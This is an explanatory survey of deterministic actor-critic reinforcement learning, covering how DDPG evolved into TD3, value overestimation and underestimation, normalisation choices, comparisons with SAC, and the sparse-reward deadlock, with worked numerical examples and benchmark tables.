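The middle column is the version of DDPG that Fujimoto and colleagues re-tuned in 2018. It also dropped the normalisation of observations and fed the action into the critic's first layer. They compared it with an OpenAI implementation close to the original settings. The re-tuned version scored 8,577 against 3,306 on the HalfCheetah running task and 3,098 against 1,844 on the Walker2d walking task, but slightly lower on Hopper and Ant. Published scores for "DDPG" can therefore differ by a factor of more than two on the same task. Because so many settings changed at once, it is unclear from these scores which change helped.

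Some designs may not need target networks. Wang and colleagues describe CrossQ, a 2024 actor-critic method that replaced them with wider critics and a variant of batch normalisation. It set a new state of the art on continuous control. In 2025, other researchers found that it became unstable when it made many updates per time step, and they added weight normalisation to correct this.

Independent Gaussian noise has largely replaced correlated noise. Fujimoto and colleagues found that correlated noise from the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process brought no performance benefit. Tianshou, a reinforcement learning library, uses Gaussian noise by default for DDPG, and its documentation reports little difference between the two.

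Correlated noise may still help. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* reports that independent noise explores too little in many tasks. The study tested two methods with stochastic policies and recommends pink noise, whose correlation lies between that of independent and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise.

Most standard implementations no longer use batch normalisation, and often nothing replaces it. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most off-policy implementations have no normalisation inside their networks.

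When researchers do normalise, they often choose layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's units using only the current sample, not the rest of the batch, so an action gets the same value during training and use. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested an algorithm related to TD3 on fixed datasets and found that layer normalisation in the critic made training faster and more stable. Adding it to the actor alone worsened performance on one of the two tasks.

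*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) combined layer normalisation with running averages for the inputs in a network that also has more parameters, as well as connections that let the input bypass some layers. Replacing DDPG's usual networks with this design raised its average return by 480 points on difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. Normalisation may account for only part of the gain, because the other changes were made at the same time.

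They also compared ways to normalise the inputs, using soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method with a stochastic policy. Batch and layer normalisation of the inputs helped little or not at all. Running averages worked as well as statistics computed in advance from an expert's data, as long as the buffer stored raw observations. If observations are normalised before they are stored, the same observation can enter the buffer with different values. For example, with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 2 is stored as 2 when the running mean is 0, but as 1 after the mean has risen to 1.

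Wang and colleagues argue that batch normalisation failed mainly because people used the wrong statistics. Their version uses running averages when updating the actor through the critic, and batch statistics elsewhere. With DrQ-v2, agents using this version learned faster than agents using layer normalisation on most of eight tasks. With DDPG, agents using it explored more of a maze than agents without normalisation.

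### Separate batches for actor and critic

DDPG normally trains the actor and critic on the same batch, although old data affects them differently. The critic can learn a lot from a transition with a large prediction error, but the gradient it provides to the actor there is unreliable. Prioritised replay, a common alternative to uniform sampling, draws such transitions more often for both networks.

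In *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks*, Lorasdagi, Cicek and colleagues (2025) sampled separately for the actor and the critic. The critic uses prioritised replay. For the actor, they draw two to five candidate batches and compute the action the current actor would take in each stored state. They then choose the batch where the differences between these actions and the stored ones look most like ordinary exploration noise. The critic trains on the stored actions, so its slope should be more reliable when the current actions are close to them.

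They tested the method with TD3 on six tasks, with ten runs per task. It beat uniform and prioritised replay on most tasks and matched uniform replay on a lunar landing task. With prioritised replay for both networks, TD3 failed to learn a useful policy on the landing task and on a two-legged walking task. When they gave the critic uniform batches and used the method's selection only for the actor, TD3 still learned all six tasks, which suggests that the actor's batch matters more than the critic's.

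The main comparison is somewhat biased towards the method because it shows the best number of candidate batches for each task. More candidates also brought no consistent gain, which is surprising if closeness to the current policy helps. Lorasdagi and colleagues suggest this is because their measure of closeness is approximate and five batches are a tiny sample of a million transitions. The extra sampling also slows training. A million steps took about 18,700 seconds with two candidates, compared with 6,100 for uniform replay and 13,900 for prioritised replay.

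### DDPG as a baseline

Today DDPG serves mainly as a component of newer methods, such as DrQ-v2, and as a baseline for comparison. A comment in Stable-Baselines3's source code for DDPG describes the algorithm as TD3 with all the "tricks" removed. Without them, DDPG scored about half as much as TD3 or less on three of four simulated locomotion tasks in the library's published results.

DDPG can outperform TD3. In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026) trained several algorithms to steer a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipeline. Their DDPG used plain networks with two layers of 256 units, τ = 0.005 and independent Gaussian noise. It completed 19 of 30 randomised test episodes and flipped the vehicle in 9. TD3 completed none because it stopped at the only corner on the route.

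Two on-policy methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), completed every episode, as did a conventional feedback controller that used no learning. DDPG took about four times as long to train as PPO and TRPO, 29 minutes against just over 7, even though it trained for 3 million steps and they trained for about 20 million. Chin and colleagues tested one trained policy per algorithm, so another training run of DDPG or TD3 might have given a quite different score.

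## Overestimated values and the TD3 corrections

DDPG's critic tends to overestimate values. Fujimoto and colleagues measured this error, explained how the actor causes it, and made three changes to the algorithm to reduce it, calling the result twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). The error appears even when an agent trains alone, so in a Markov game it would remain even if every other agent's policy were frozen.

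### Overestimation, variance and divergence

The critic's error is its estimate minus the true value, Q(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a). Overestimation means this error is positive on average for the actions the policy chooses. It differs from variance, which is the scatter of the estimates around their own average, and from divergence, in which the estimates grow without limit.

Suppose the true value is 50. If five critics trained in the same way estimate 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, their estimates have variance but no overestimation on average. If all five estimate 60, they overestimate by 10 and have no variance. If the estimates keep climbing during training, from 60 to 600 to 6,000, they diverge.

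When an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, variance in the critic's estimates causes overestimation. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and the critic's errors are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is −1 only if both errors are −1, which happens a quarter of the time. The higher estimate therefore averages ¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.5, even though each estimate is correct on average. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.998.

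Bootstrapping then adds up the errors of successive steps. If every training target adds a constant error b to the error already in the next estimate, the total error e satisfies

e = b + γe, so e = b/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 this is 100b, so an error of 0.5 per step grows to 50, half the value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever.

The critic's errors can mislead the actor when they differ between actions. If the critic's estimate is 50 too high for a poor action and 5 too high for a good one, the poor action can look better. A uniform error would not mislead the actor, because the actor's updates depend only on how the critic's estimate changes with the action.

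Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether DDPG overestimates values in practice by training it on the simulated tasks Hopper and Walker2d. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high on both tasks.

### How an actor causes overestimation

DDPG's actor takes only small steps up the critic's gradient, but these steps can produce the same overestimation bias as Q-learning's explicit maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose every action a has a true value of 0, the actor currently chooses a = 0, and the critic's estimate is either a or −a with equal probability. The estimate is right on average at every action. But a step of 0.1 up the gradient takes the action to 0.1 in the first case and −0.1 in the second. The critic's estimate at the new action is 0.1 in both cases, while the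 true value is still 0.

The general argument by Fujimoto and colleagues compares two small updates of equal length from the same starting policy. One follows the critic's slope and leads to policy A. The other follows the slope of the true values and leads to policy B. With all values averaged over the states the starting policy visits:

1. The critic's estimate for A is at least as high as its estimate for B, because A lies in the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest.
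2. The critic's estimate for B is at least as high as B's true value. This is an assumption.
3. B's true value is at least as high as A's, because B lies in the direction that raises the true value fastest.

Together, these three comparisons imply that the critic's estimate for A is at least as high as A's true value. The agent moves to A, so the critic overestimates the value of the agent's new policy unless all three comparisons are exact ties.

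Step 2 assumes that the critic is not already too low. In the example above, a critic that was also 0.2 too low everywhere would estimate −0.1 at the new action, which is still an underestimate. The argument also does not show how large the bias is. If the two updates can differ in length, the proof needs the stronger assumption that the critic is right on average for the starting policy and for policies slightly closer to B.

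The bias can reinforce itself. When the critic overestimates a poor action, the actor moves towards it. The target actor follows, so the inflated estimate enters the training targets for earlier states and raises the critic's estimates there too. New data can correct the error once the agent tries the action, but by then the actor may have moved to another overestimated action.

In the target-network test on the hopping task, fast-updating targets caused divergence only while the actor kept learning, which fits this account. The test covers a single task, but it suggests delaying the actor's updates until the critic's errors shrink.

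### The three changes in TD3

TD3 has two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, each with a target copy. Both learn from the same target:

y = r + γ min( Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã) ), with ã = μ′(s′) + clipped noise.

Two existing remedies from Q-learning had helped less. Double DQN chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network. In an actor-critic method this barely reduced overestimation, because the actor changes so slowly that the two networks stay too similar. The actor-critic version of the older Double Q-learning trains two critics, each with its own actor. To compute a critic's target, that critic's actor chooses the next action and the other critic evaluates it. This worked better but left some overestimation, because the critics share a replay buffer and learn from each other's estimates.

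Taking the lower estimate is more cautious. In the example with two actions, suppose a second critic has independent errors of the same kind. If the first critic picks the action, its estimate for that action averages 0.5 and the second critic's averages 0. The lower of the two is +1 only if both are +1, which has probability ¾ × ½ = ⅜, and −1 otherwise, so it averages −0.25. Taking the minimum replaces overestimation with underestimation here, and it requires training a second critic. MATD3, a multi-agent version of TD3, applies the same correction to centralised critics.

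Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation far less harmful, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so does not spread their errors. The minimum of the two critics' estimates is also lower where those estimates are noisier, which favours states with reliable estimates. This makes updates safer, but it may discourage the agent from visiting states it knows little about.

The "delayed" in TD3's name refers to the actor. The critics train at every time step, but the actor and all the target networks change only at every second step, so the critics can reduce their errors before each actor update. With τ = 0.005, a target network needs about 276 critic updates to move halfway toward a change in the network it tracks, rather than the 138 it would need with updates at every step. A longer delay should reduce the critics' errors further, but the actor would get too few updates.

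The noise on the target action reduces the effect of narrow peaks in the critic's estimates on its training targets. The program draws the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and limits it to ±0.5. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0 everywhere except for a false peak of 10, which is 0.1 wide and centred on the target action. Without noise, the target would include the full 10. With noise, the action lands on the peak about 20% of the time, so the peak contributes about 2 on average. The drawback is that the noise also flattens real narrow peaks, because the critic now learns the value of a slightly noisy policy.

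### What each change contributed

Fujimoto and colleagues removed each change from TD3 in turn and added the minimum alone to their re-tuned DDPG. The table shows average scores over the last ten evaluations, from ten runs of one million steps each.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
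| Without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without target noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Re-tuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Re-tuned DDPG with the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

On Ant, a four-legged walking task, the minimum accounts for most of the improvement. Removing it lowers the score from 4,185 to 850, and adding it alone to the re-tuned DDPG raises the score from 564 to 3,819. On HalfCheetah, removing it does not lower the score, and adding it alone lowers the score by almost 2,000. On Hopper, the improvement depends on combining the changes. Removing any one of them lowers the score by about 900 points or more, and no single change raises the re-tuned DDPG above 1,465.

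These results show that the harm from taking the minimum can cancel its benefit. Overestimation may still be harmful on HalfCheetah, because the ablation reports scores and not the critic's errors.

Part of the published gap between DDPG and TD3 also comes from implementation. On HalfCheetah, the older DDPG implementation scored 3,306, the re-tuned one 8,577 and TD3 9,637, so re-tuning accounts for about 83% of the gap. On Ant, the scores were 1,005, 889 and 4,372, so re-tuning did not narrow the gap. These figures are the highest average scores during training, a different measure from the one in the table.

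### Underestimation

Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, worked out when the minimum becomes too low. They treated the errors of the two critics as normally distributed. If both have the same average error e, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the average error of the minimum is

e − σ√((1 − ρ)/π).

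With e = 0.3, σ = 1 and independent errors, the bias is −0.26, an underestimate. With a correlation of 0.9, it is +0.12, so overestimation remains. Taking the minimum therefore barely corrects the bias when the critics are very similar, and overcorrects it when they are noisy and independent.

Saglam and colleagues measured the critics' errors during TD3 training and found that the critics first overestimated the true values and later underestimated them. The underestimation kept growing on Ant, where the true values kept rising, but levelled off on Humanoid, Swimmer and BipedalWalker. They argue that underestimation matters because the agent may neglect a good action for a long time if its estimated value is too low.

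One remedy for TD3's underestimation adds a third critic and uses min(max(Q₁′, Q₂′), Q₃′) in the target. This halves the underestimation if the three critics' errors are independent, normal and equally large. In tests on 12 tasks, the bias became negligible and scores improved over TD3.

Other methods make the amount of caution adjustable by using the average of the critics' estimates minus β times their standard deviation. For estimates of 10 and 6, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, so β = 1 gives 6, the same as the minimum, and β = 0 gives the average. Some of these methods adjust β during training, based on either the critics' estimated error or the rewards the agent earns.

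### Soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the main stochastic alternative to TD3. The agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. The usual target, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *FlashSAC*, is

y = r + γ( min( Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′) ) − α log π(a′|s′) ),

where a′ is a sample from the current policy π and α sets the size of the bonus. At α = 0.2, an action with probability density 0.5 adds 0.14 to the next value, and one with density 2 subtracts 0.14. SAC therefore learns how much to explore, while TD3 needs a designer to choose the noise. Sampling a′ also spreads the target over nearby actions, much as TD3's target noise does.

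SAC adopted TD3's practice of taking the minimum of two critics' estimates. The 2018 comparison used an earlier version of SAC without this minimum, and ran it with one update per time step instead of the recommended four. It scored only 2,347 on HalfCheetah. Fujimoto and colleagues noted that the newer version was competitive with TD3 on most tasks.

The two performed similarly in later tests. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) ran both for five million steps on five tasks, with ten runs per task. They also tested TQC, which predicts a distribution of returns and discards its highest values, and their own method, TD7.

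| Task | TD3 | SAC | TQC | TD7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,337 | 15,526 | 17,459 | 18,165 |
| Hopper | 3,682 | 3,167 | 3,462 | 4,075 |
| Walker2d | 5,078 | 5,681 | 6,137 | 7,397 |
| Ant | 5,589 | 4,615 | 6,329 | 10,133 |
| Humanoid | 5,433 | 6,555 | 8,361 | 10,281 |

After one million steps, TD3 was ahead of SAC on four of the five tasks. Later, SAC was ahead on three and behind on two.

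### Better inputs for the critic

TD7 is a deterministic method built on TD3. It trains an extra network to predict a compressed description of the next state from the current state and action. The critic receives this prediction as an additional input, so it doesn't have to learn the environment's dynamics from value errors alone. TD7 also uses prioritised replay and keeps a copy of the best policy so far. It improved on TD3 by an average of 277% after 300,000 steps and 51% after five million.

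The larger input created a new source of overestimation. On Ant, the critic's estimates sometimes jumped far above their usual range, and the agent's rewards dropped at the same time. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation, meaning unrealistic estimates for actions that are rare in the data. They limit the next value in each target to the range of the critic's past estimates for stored actions. If those estimates lie between 0 and 400, a next value of 3,000 is reduced to 400. This keeps the jump from spreading until new experience corrects the critic.

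A successor, MR.Q, keeps TD3's minimum and target noise but relies even more on learned descriptions of states and actions. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) tested it on 118 environments with the same settings. It had the best average results on two sets of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and scored slightly below TD7 on the five older locomotion tasks.

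Replacing the minimum in MR.Q's target with the average of the two critics lowered the score on the locomotion tasks by 0.09, where 1 is TD3's score, and made no clear difference on the other three benchmarks. Leaving the learned descriptions untrained lowered the locomotion score by 0.56. The minimum therefore mattered far less than it had for TD3 on Ant in 2018. Better inputs may not be the only reason, because MR.Q also uses several real rewards in each target before it bootstraps.

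### Layer normalisation in critics

Layer normalisation in the critic limits extrapolation without restricting which actions the actor can try. Suppose two units in a layer have the values 1 and 3, and a more extreme action doubles them to 2 and 6. After normalisation, both pairs become −1 and 1, so the layers above receive the same input. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) shows that, with this normalisation, the size of the last layer's weights limits the critic's estimates, even for actions outside the data.

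This limit does not make the estimates accurate, and it rises if the weights grow, but it removes one way the critic can diverge. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) proves a related bound on the instability that off-policy data can cause in a critic with layer normalisation. For learning from fixed datasets, *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) found that slow target networks and double critics both helped prevent divergence, and that adding layer normalisation improved scores significantly further.

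In the largest comparison here, *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024), Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested 64 versions of SAC on 14 tasks, with ten runs per version and task. They measured overestimation by comparing the critic's output with actual returns. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than taking the minimum of two critics did. Taking the minimum helped on locomotion tasks but significantly lowered scores on the robot manipulation tasks of the MetaWorld benchmark.

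Layer normalisation was not a general solution either, as it also performed poorly on MetaWorld. In most experiments, agents that overestimated more scored lower, which supports the concern about this bias. On the hardest tasks, which involve a simulated dog, the size of the critic's gradients predicted scores better than overestimation did. Because Nauman and colleagues tested only SAC, their results may not carry over fully to deterministic actors.

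Two studies of humanoid robots suggest that layer normalisation and taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates partly replace each other. In *FastTD3* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues used no layer normalisation and found that the minimum generally worked better than the average. Later that year, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, they added layer normalisation and found the opposite. A designer who adds layer normalisation to TD3 should therefore test the minimum against the average instead of keeping the minimum by default.

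### Distributional critics

FastTD3 also replaces TD3's critics with distributional ones, which predict the probabilities of different returns instead of a single average. A common type assigns probabilities to a fixed list of returns, for example from −100 to 100. The average it estimates can't leave that range, so it can't diverge, but it can still be too high.

*D2 Actor Critic* (2025) therefore applies TD3's correction to whole distributions. If one critic predicts returns of 0 and 20 with equal probability and the other predicts 8 with certainty, the target uses the second critic's whole distribution because its average is lower (8 rather than 10). Taking the lower value at each point would mix the two critics' predictions.

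The fixed range has to suit the task's rewards, since a range that is too narrow cuts off real returns and one that is too wide spaces the listed returns too far apart. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses TD3 as the base for a method that learns the range. *FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the range by predicting the mean and spread of a normal distribution.

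### Deterministic and stochastic methods in 2026

FastTD3 kept TD3 competitive mainly by training it on much more varied data. It runs many simulations in parallel and uses batches of 32,768 transitions, compared with 100 in the original TD3. It solved a range of humanoid tasks in under three hours on a single graphics processor, while earlier methods had failed on many tasks of the same benchmark after 48 hours. The parallel simulations probably also help with exploration, a weak point of deterministic actors, because they reach many different states at once.

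In the first *FastTD3* experiments, the same recipe made SAC faster but unstable. By December 2025, Seo and colleagues had developed a stable version, FastSAC, by adding layer normalisation, no longer taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates, and re-tuning exploration. FastTD3 and FastSAC both trained humanoid robots to walk in about 15 minutes, and FastSAC was slightly ahead in several settings. This change in ranking within a few months shows how much these comparisons depend on tuning.

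Papers on newer stochastic methods report larger advantages. FastDSAC, which learns to divide its exploration noise among a robot's joints, reached 1.8 times FastTD3's final return on a humanoid basketball task and 3.5 times on a balancing task. These were two of the hardest tasks in the study, and Xue and colleagues still describe deterministic methods as the most reliable baselines for controlling whole humanoids.

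Kim and colleagues found FastTD3 less reliable than their own method, FlashSAC. In one set of experiments, FlashSAC learned all 25 tasks, while FastTD3 often failed or scored lower, including on a four-legged walking task. FlashSAC used the same settings for every task except for the discount factor, while the competing methods were tuned for each task. But FlashSAC's networks have about 2.5 million parameters, compared with roughly 0.2 million for FastTD3, and it limits the size of weights, features and gradients. Its stochastic actor may therefore explain only a small part of its advantage.

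TD3 also trailed in a comparison with fewer such differences. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trained three algorithms to make a simulated humanoid imitate 13 recorded movements, with five runs per movement. PPO reached an average return of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080. All three kept the humanoid going for about the same length of time, so the gap reflects how well it imitated the movements more than how often it fell. The algorithms shared one settings file, which may have suited PPO better.

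TD3 is still used where control signals are continuous and experience is hard to collect. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it, and a 2026 framework for personalising powered knee and ankle prostheses uses it to tune the controller. During the prosthesis tests on hardware, the actor ran without exploration noise for safety.

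## Stalled learning under sparse rewards

In tasks with sparse rewards, where almost every action earns nothing, DDPG can stop learning even when its critic is exactly right. In *The Problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) studied runs in which the agent keeps finding a reward but never learns to seek it. Like overestimation, this failure can affect an agent that trains alone.

### The 1D-toy task

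Matheron and colleagues built a simple task called 1D-toy. The state s is a position between 0 and 1, and the action a is a move between −0.1 and 0.1. Every episode starts at s = 0. The next position is s + a, cut off at 0 and 1. If s + a is below 0, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. All other steps earn 0, and the episode stops after 50 steps. From s = 0, a single step to the left of any size solves the task.

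In an experiment with 10,000 random seeds, DDPG succeeded in 94% of runs with correlated Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise. This noise restarts from zero in each episode, so it hardly changes the first few actions. A second version of the experiment used occasional random actions instead. With probability 10%, the agent ignored its actor and picked any action at random, which gave every policy at least a 5% chance of a reward on the first step. About 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 steps.

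In every failed run, the actor chose 0.1 (full speed to the right) in all states, although the training data contained rewards. After each unsuccessful episode, the program trained on 50 batches of 100 transitions, and about six of those 5,000 samples had a reward.

Runs succeeded more often when the agent found its first reward early. In 63% of runs the agent found it within 50 steps, and all of these runs succeeded. The success rate was 96% when the agent found it later, and 87% when it had found nothing in the first 1,600 steps.

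### How the deadlock forms

The actor first drifts to an extreme action, even before any reward appears. Matheron and colleagues tested this with a version of the task that has no rewards. In ten runs, the actor quickly moved from its initial action of about 0 to −0.1 or 0.1 in every state. The output of a newly initialised critic varies slightly with the action, and each update moves the actor towards actions that increase this output. The drift is probably so fast because Adam, a common optimiser, rescales gradients, so even tiny gradients can produce steps of normal size.

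If the actor drifts to 0.1, the critic learns the value of always moving right. A first action that crosses 0 earns 1. After any other action, the agent moves right for the rest of the episode and earns nothing. The correct values for this policy are therefore

Q(s, a) = 1 if s + a < 0, and 0 otherwise.

In the starting state, Q is 1 for every step to the left and 0 for every step to the right. The actor chooses 0.1, where the slope of Q with respect to the action is zero, so the actor receives no gradient.

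The critic's targets stop changing too. Suppose the buffer contains a step from 0.05 to 0.03. From 0.03, the agent could get a reward of 1 by moving left by 0.05, so with γ = 0.99 the stored step should be worth 0.99. But DDPG computes the target with the actor's action at 0.03, which is 0.1, and gets 0.99 × Q(0.03, 0.1) = 0, the same value the critic already estimates for this step. For a step that crosses 0, the target and the estimate are both 1. No possible transition produces an error, so neither network changes.

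Better data therefore cannot get a stalled agent learning again. Matheron and colleagues had an optimal policy choose all the actions after 20,000 steps, and the stalled runs still did not recover.

### When the deadlock applies

The actor drifts to the right in about half of the runs, but only 1% of runs fail. Matheron and colleagues attribute the low failure rate to the neural network, which cannot represent a sudden jump from 0 to 1. It usually learns a smooth slope instead, and the actor can follow this slope to the reward if it reaches the actor's action. In a failed run they examined closely, the critic had a small peak at 0.1 and a valley between that peak and the rewarded actions. The actor was stuck on the peak, so the theory's slope of exactly zero is an idealisation.

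They also proved that Q is piecewise constant in any deterministic environment where rewards are sparse, take a limited number of values and end the episode. In such an environment, Q is γᴺ times the final reward, where N is the number of further actions the policy needs to reach it. A small change in the action usually leaves N the same. Suppose the policy in 1D-toy always moves left by 0.1 and the agent is at 0.25. Actions of −0.02 and 0.02 both leave the agent three moves from the reward, so both have a Q-value of 0.99³ ≈ 0.970. An action of −0.06 leaves it two moves away and has a Q-value of 0.99² ≈ 0.980.

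The proof applies less well to environments with random dynamics. If the environment adds a random push between −0.2 and 0.2 to every move in 1D-toy, an action of 0.1 at the start earns an immediate reward 25% of the time, and an action of 0.05 earns one 37.5% of the time. The critic's estimate now rises as the action moves left. Pushes of at most 0.05 would not help at the start, because neither an action of 0.1 nor the actions close to it could earn an immediate reward.

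If rewards do not end the episode, the argument must also assume that the actor's own actions never earn a reward. The proof also leaves out target networks and assumes that the critic converges to the correct values of the current policy, which no theorem guarantees for neural networks.

### Other failures with similar symptoms

A deadlocked agent regularly finds the reward, unlike an agent that explores too poorly to ever find it. On harder tasks, deadlock and poor exploration can occur together. Matheron and colleagues changed the HalfCheetah running task to give a reward only above a certain speed. They let a good pre-trained policy act in one episode out of 20 so that the buffer always held useful examples. DDPG did much better with these examples but still did not solve the task.

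The deadlock also differs from overestimation, because the critic in the idealised deadlock has no error. TD3 uses the same kind of actor update and evaluates the actor's next action in its targets, so Matheron and colleagues expect it to fail in the same way.

Extrapolation error, which also affected TD7, does involve an inaccurate critic, because the critic must estimate the values of actions that are rare or absent in the data. Suppose the data for some state contain only actions between 0 and 0.5, whose values rise linearly from 0 to 5. A critic that extends this line estimates a value of 10 for an action of 1, even if the true value is 0.

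An agent with a fixed dataset cannot try the action and discover the mistake, as an agent that collects its own data would. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained DDPG on three sets of data that other agents had collected in the Hopper task: a million varied transitions from another agent's training, a million transitions from an expert, and the experience of a second DDPG agent as it was learning. In all three cases, the agent did much worse than the one that gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the third case, both agents trained on identical data, yet the one that did not choose the actions did worse in every trial. Their remedy restricts the agent to actions that resemble those in the data. This would not break the deadlock in 1D-toy, where the agent's data already include the right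 action.

The deadly triad is the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which together can make value estimates diverge. The single-weight critic whose estimate grew forever without a target network had all three. One weight determined both values, the target contained the second value, and the critic trained only on the first transition even though the agent would go on to the second. In the deadlock, the values settle instead of growing, and this would happen even if the critic used no function approximation and stored a separate, exact value for every state and action.

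### Saturated actors

The deadlock sets one factor of the deterministic policy gradient, the critic's slope, to zero. The other factor, the slope of the actor's output with respect to its weights, can also vanish, because the actor's last layer usually applies tanh, which maps any number x into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at x = 0, about 0.01 at x = 3 and about 0.0002 at x = 5. An actor whose outputs before tanh are large in magnitude is therefore saturated, meaning that its actions are stuck near their limits and barely change even when the critic's slope is steep. The stuck actors in 1D-toy had also reached the limit of their range, so saturation may have made it harder for them to escape.

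In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) found saturation in DrQ-v2, the DDPG-based method that learns from camera images. On a walking task, a few of 40 runs failed early, and most of those never recovered. In the failed runs they examined, the actions stayed close to ±1 and the actor's gradients were tiny, although the agent received rewards from the start. Neither the initial weights nor the quality of the image features explained the failures. All runs seemed to begin with saturated actors, but most escaped saturation.

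They tested two simple remedies. One adds a small penalty on the squared raw outputs, and the other scales the actor's last hidden layer to a fixed length. On the walking task, both raised the average score from 769 to about 956. The standard deviation between runs fell from 350 to 15 with the penalty and to 8 with the scaling. On a reaching task, however, the penalty lowered the average from 678 to 585. Fujimoto and colleagues added a similar penalty to MR.Q, the 2025 method derived from TD3, to help avoid local minima when rewards are sparse.

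Delaying training until the first reward should help if drift before that reward is the main problem. Bjorck and colleagues tried this on four sparse-reward tasks, and the average score rose only from 690 to 705. However, their agent already had both remedies for saturation, so there may have been little harmful drift left to prevent.

Saturation can also stop exploration if the noise is added before tanh, because a raw output of 10 plus or minus 0.3 gives almost exactly 1 every time. DrQ-v2 adds noise after tanh, so a saturated agent still tries different actions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL*, found this problem when they removed SAC's bonus for random choices. On a humanoid task, most raw outputs in the action dimension they plotted were far outside −10 to 10, and the agent hardly explored in that dimension. On a simpler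 walking task, the outputs stayed small and the bonus made little difference.

Their solution divides the raw outputs by their average size whenever that average exceeds 1. Outputs of 12, −6 and 3 have an average size of 7, so they become about 1.71, −0.86 and 0.43. A simplified version of TD3 with this change matched SAC on five tasks. But when Bjorck and colleagues applied the same scaling to DrQ-v2, the score on a two-link pendulum task fell from 122 to 13. They suspect that the task needs more extreme actions than the scaling allows.

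Stochastic actors trained with an entropy bonus can saturate too. In *Beyond Distributions*, a 2025 study of a trained SAC policy, 46.4% of sampled actions fell where the slope of tanh was below 0.05. Saturation alone does not show that learning has failed, because the best action in many tasks is at the limit of the action range.

### Remedies for the deadlock

Matheron and colleagues replaced DDPG's actor update with a search. For each state in the batch, the program samples 100 random actions, picks the one with the highest estimated value and trains the actor to output it. In the 1D-toy deadlock, about half of the samples at the start would be steps to the left, with a value of 1. This version quickly reached 100% success and also outperformed DDPG on sparse versions of HalfCheetah and a reaching task.

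Random search becomes much less effective as the number of action dimensions grows. Suppose a good action must fall within a particular fifth of the range in each dimension. With one dimension, 100 samples almost certainly include a good action. With six, a random action is good with probability 0.2⁶, and 100 samples include a good one only about 0.6% of the time.

SAC also solved 1D-toy immediately. It samples from a range of actions, so both its actor and its targets can reflect rewards that a deterministic policy would miss.

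Another proposal is to compute the critic's target with the best next action instead of the actor's choice. This would correct the values in 1D-toy but might not give the actor a slope. At the start, every step to the left would be worth 1, and every step to the right shorter than 0.1 would be worth 0.99. Because these values are constant on each side, an actor following the slope of an exact critic would still get no direction from it, so the agent also needs a way to compare distant actions.

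Taking the minimum of two critics, as TD3 does, can cause a separate problem in the targets when rewards are sparse. If one critic outputs 0 everywhere, the minimum is 0 wherever the other is positive, so nearly all targets are 0 and the second critic learns to output 0 as well. Bjorck and colleagues used the average of the two critics in the targets and kept the minimum for the actor's update. On the four sparse tasks, this raised the mean score from 690 to 788. Using the critics' average for both the targets and the actor's update lowered the mean score to 505.

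Designers can also add intermediate rewards, such as a small bonus for moving closer to the goal. These rewards help the critic learn values that vary with the action, which gives the actor a gradient to follow, but a badly chosen bonus can change which policy is best.

### Local optima in the critic

An actor can also get stuck when the critic is far from flat. In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) studied tasks where the value has several separate peaks. In some of these tasks, only actions inside certain regions have any effect. A TD3 actor often stopped at a lower peak.

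Their method trains several actors in sequence. Suppose the critic has peaks of 5 and 8 and the first actor reaches the lower one. The second actor trains on a modified critic that raises every value below 5 to 5, so the lower peak disappears. The new flat areas would give this actor no gradient, so the method trains a smooth approximation of the modified critic. The agent then takes whichever of the actors' proposed actions has the highest value under the original critic.

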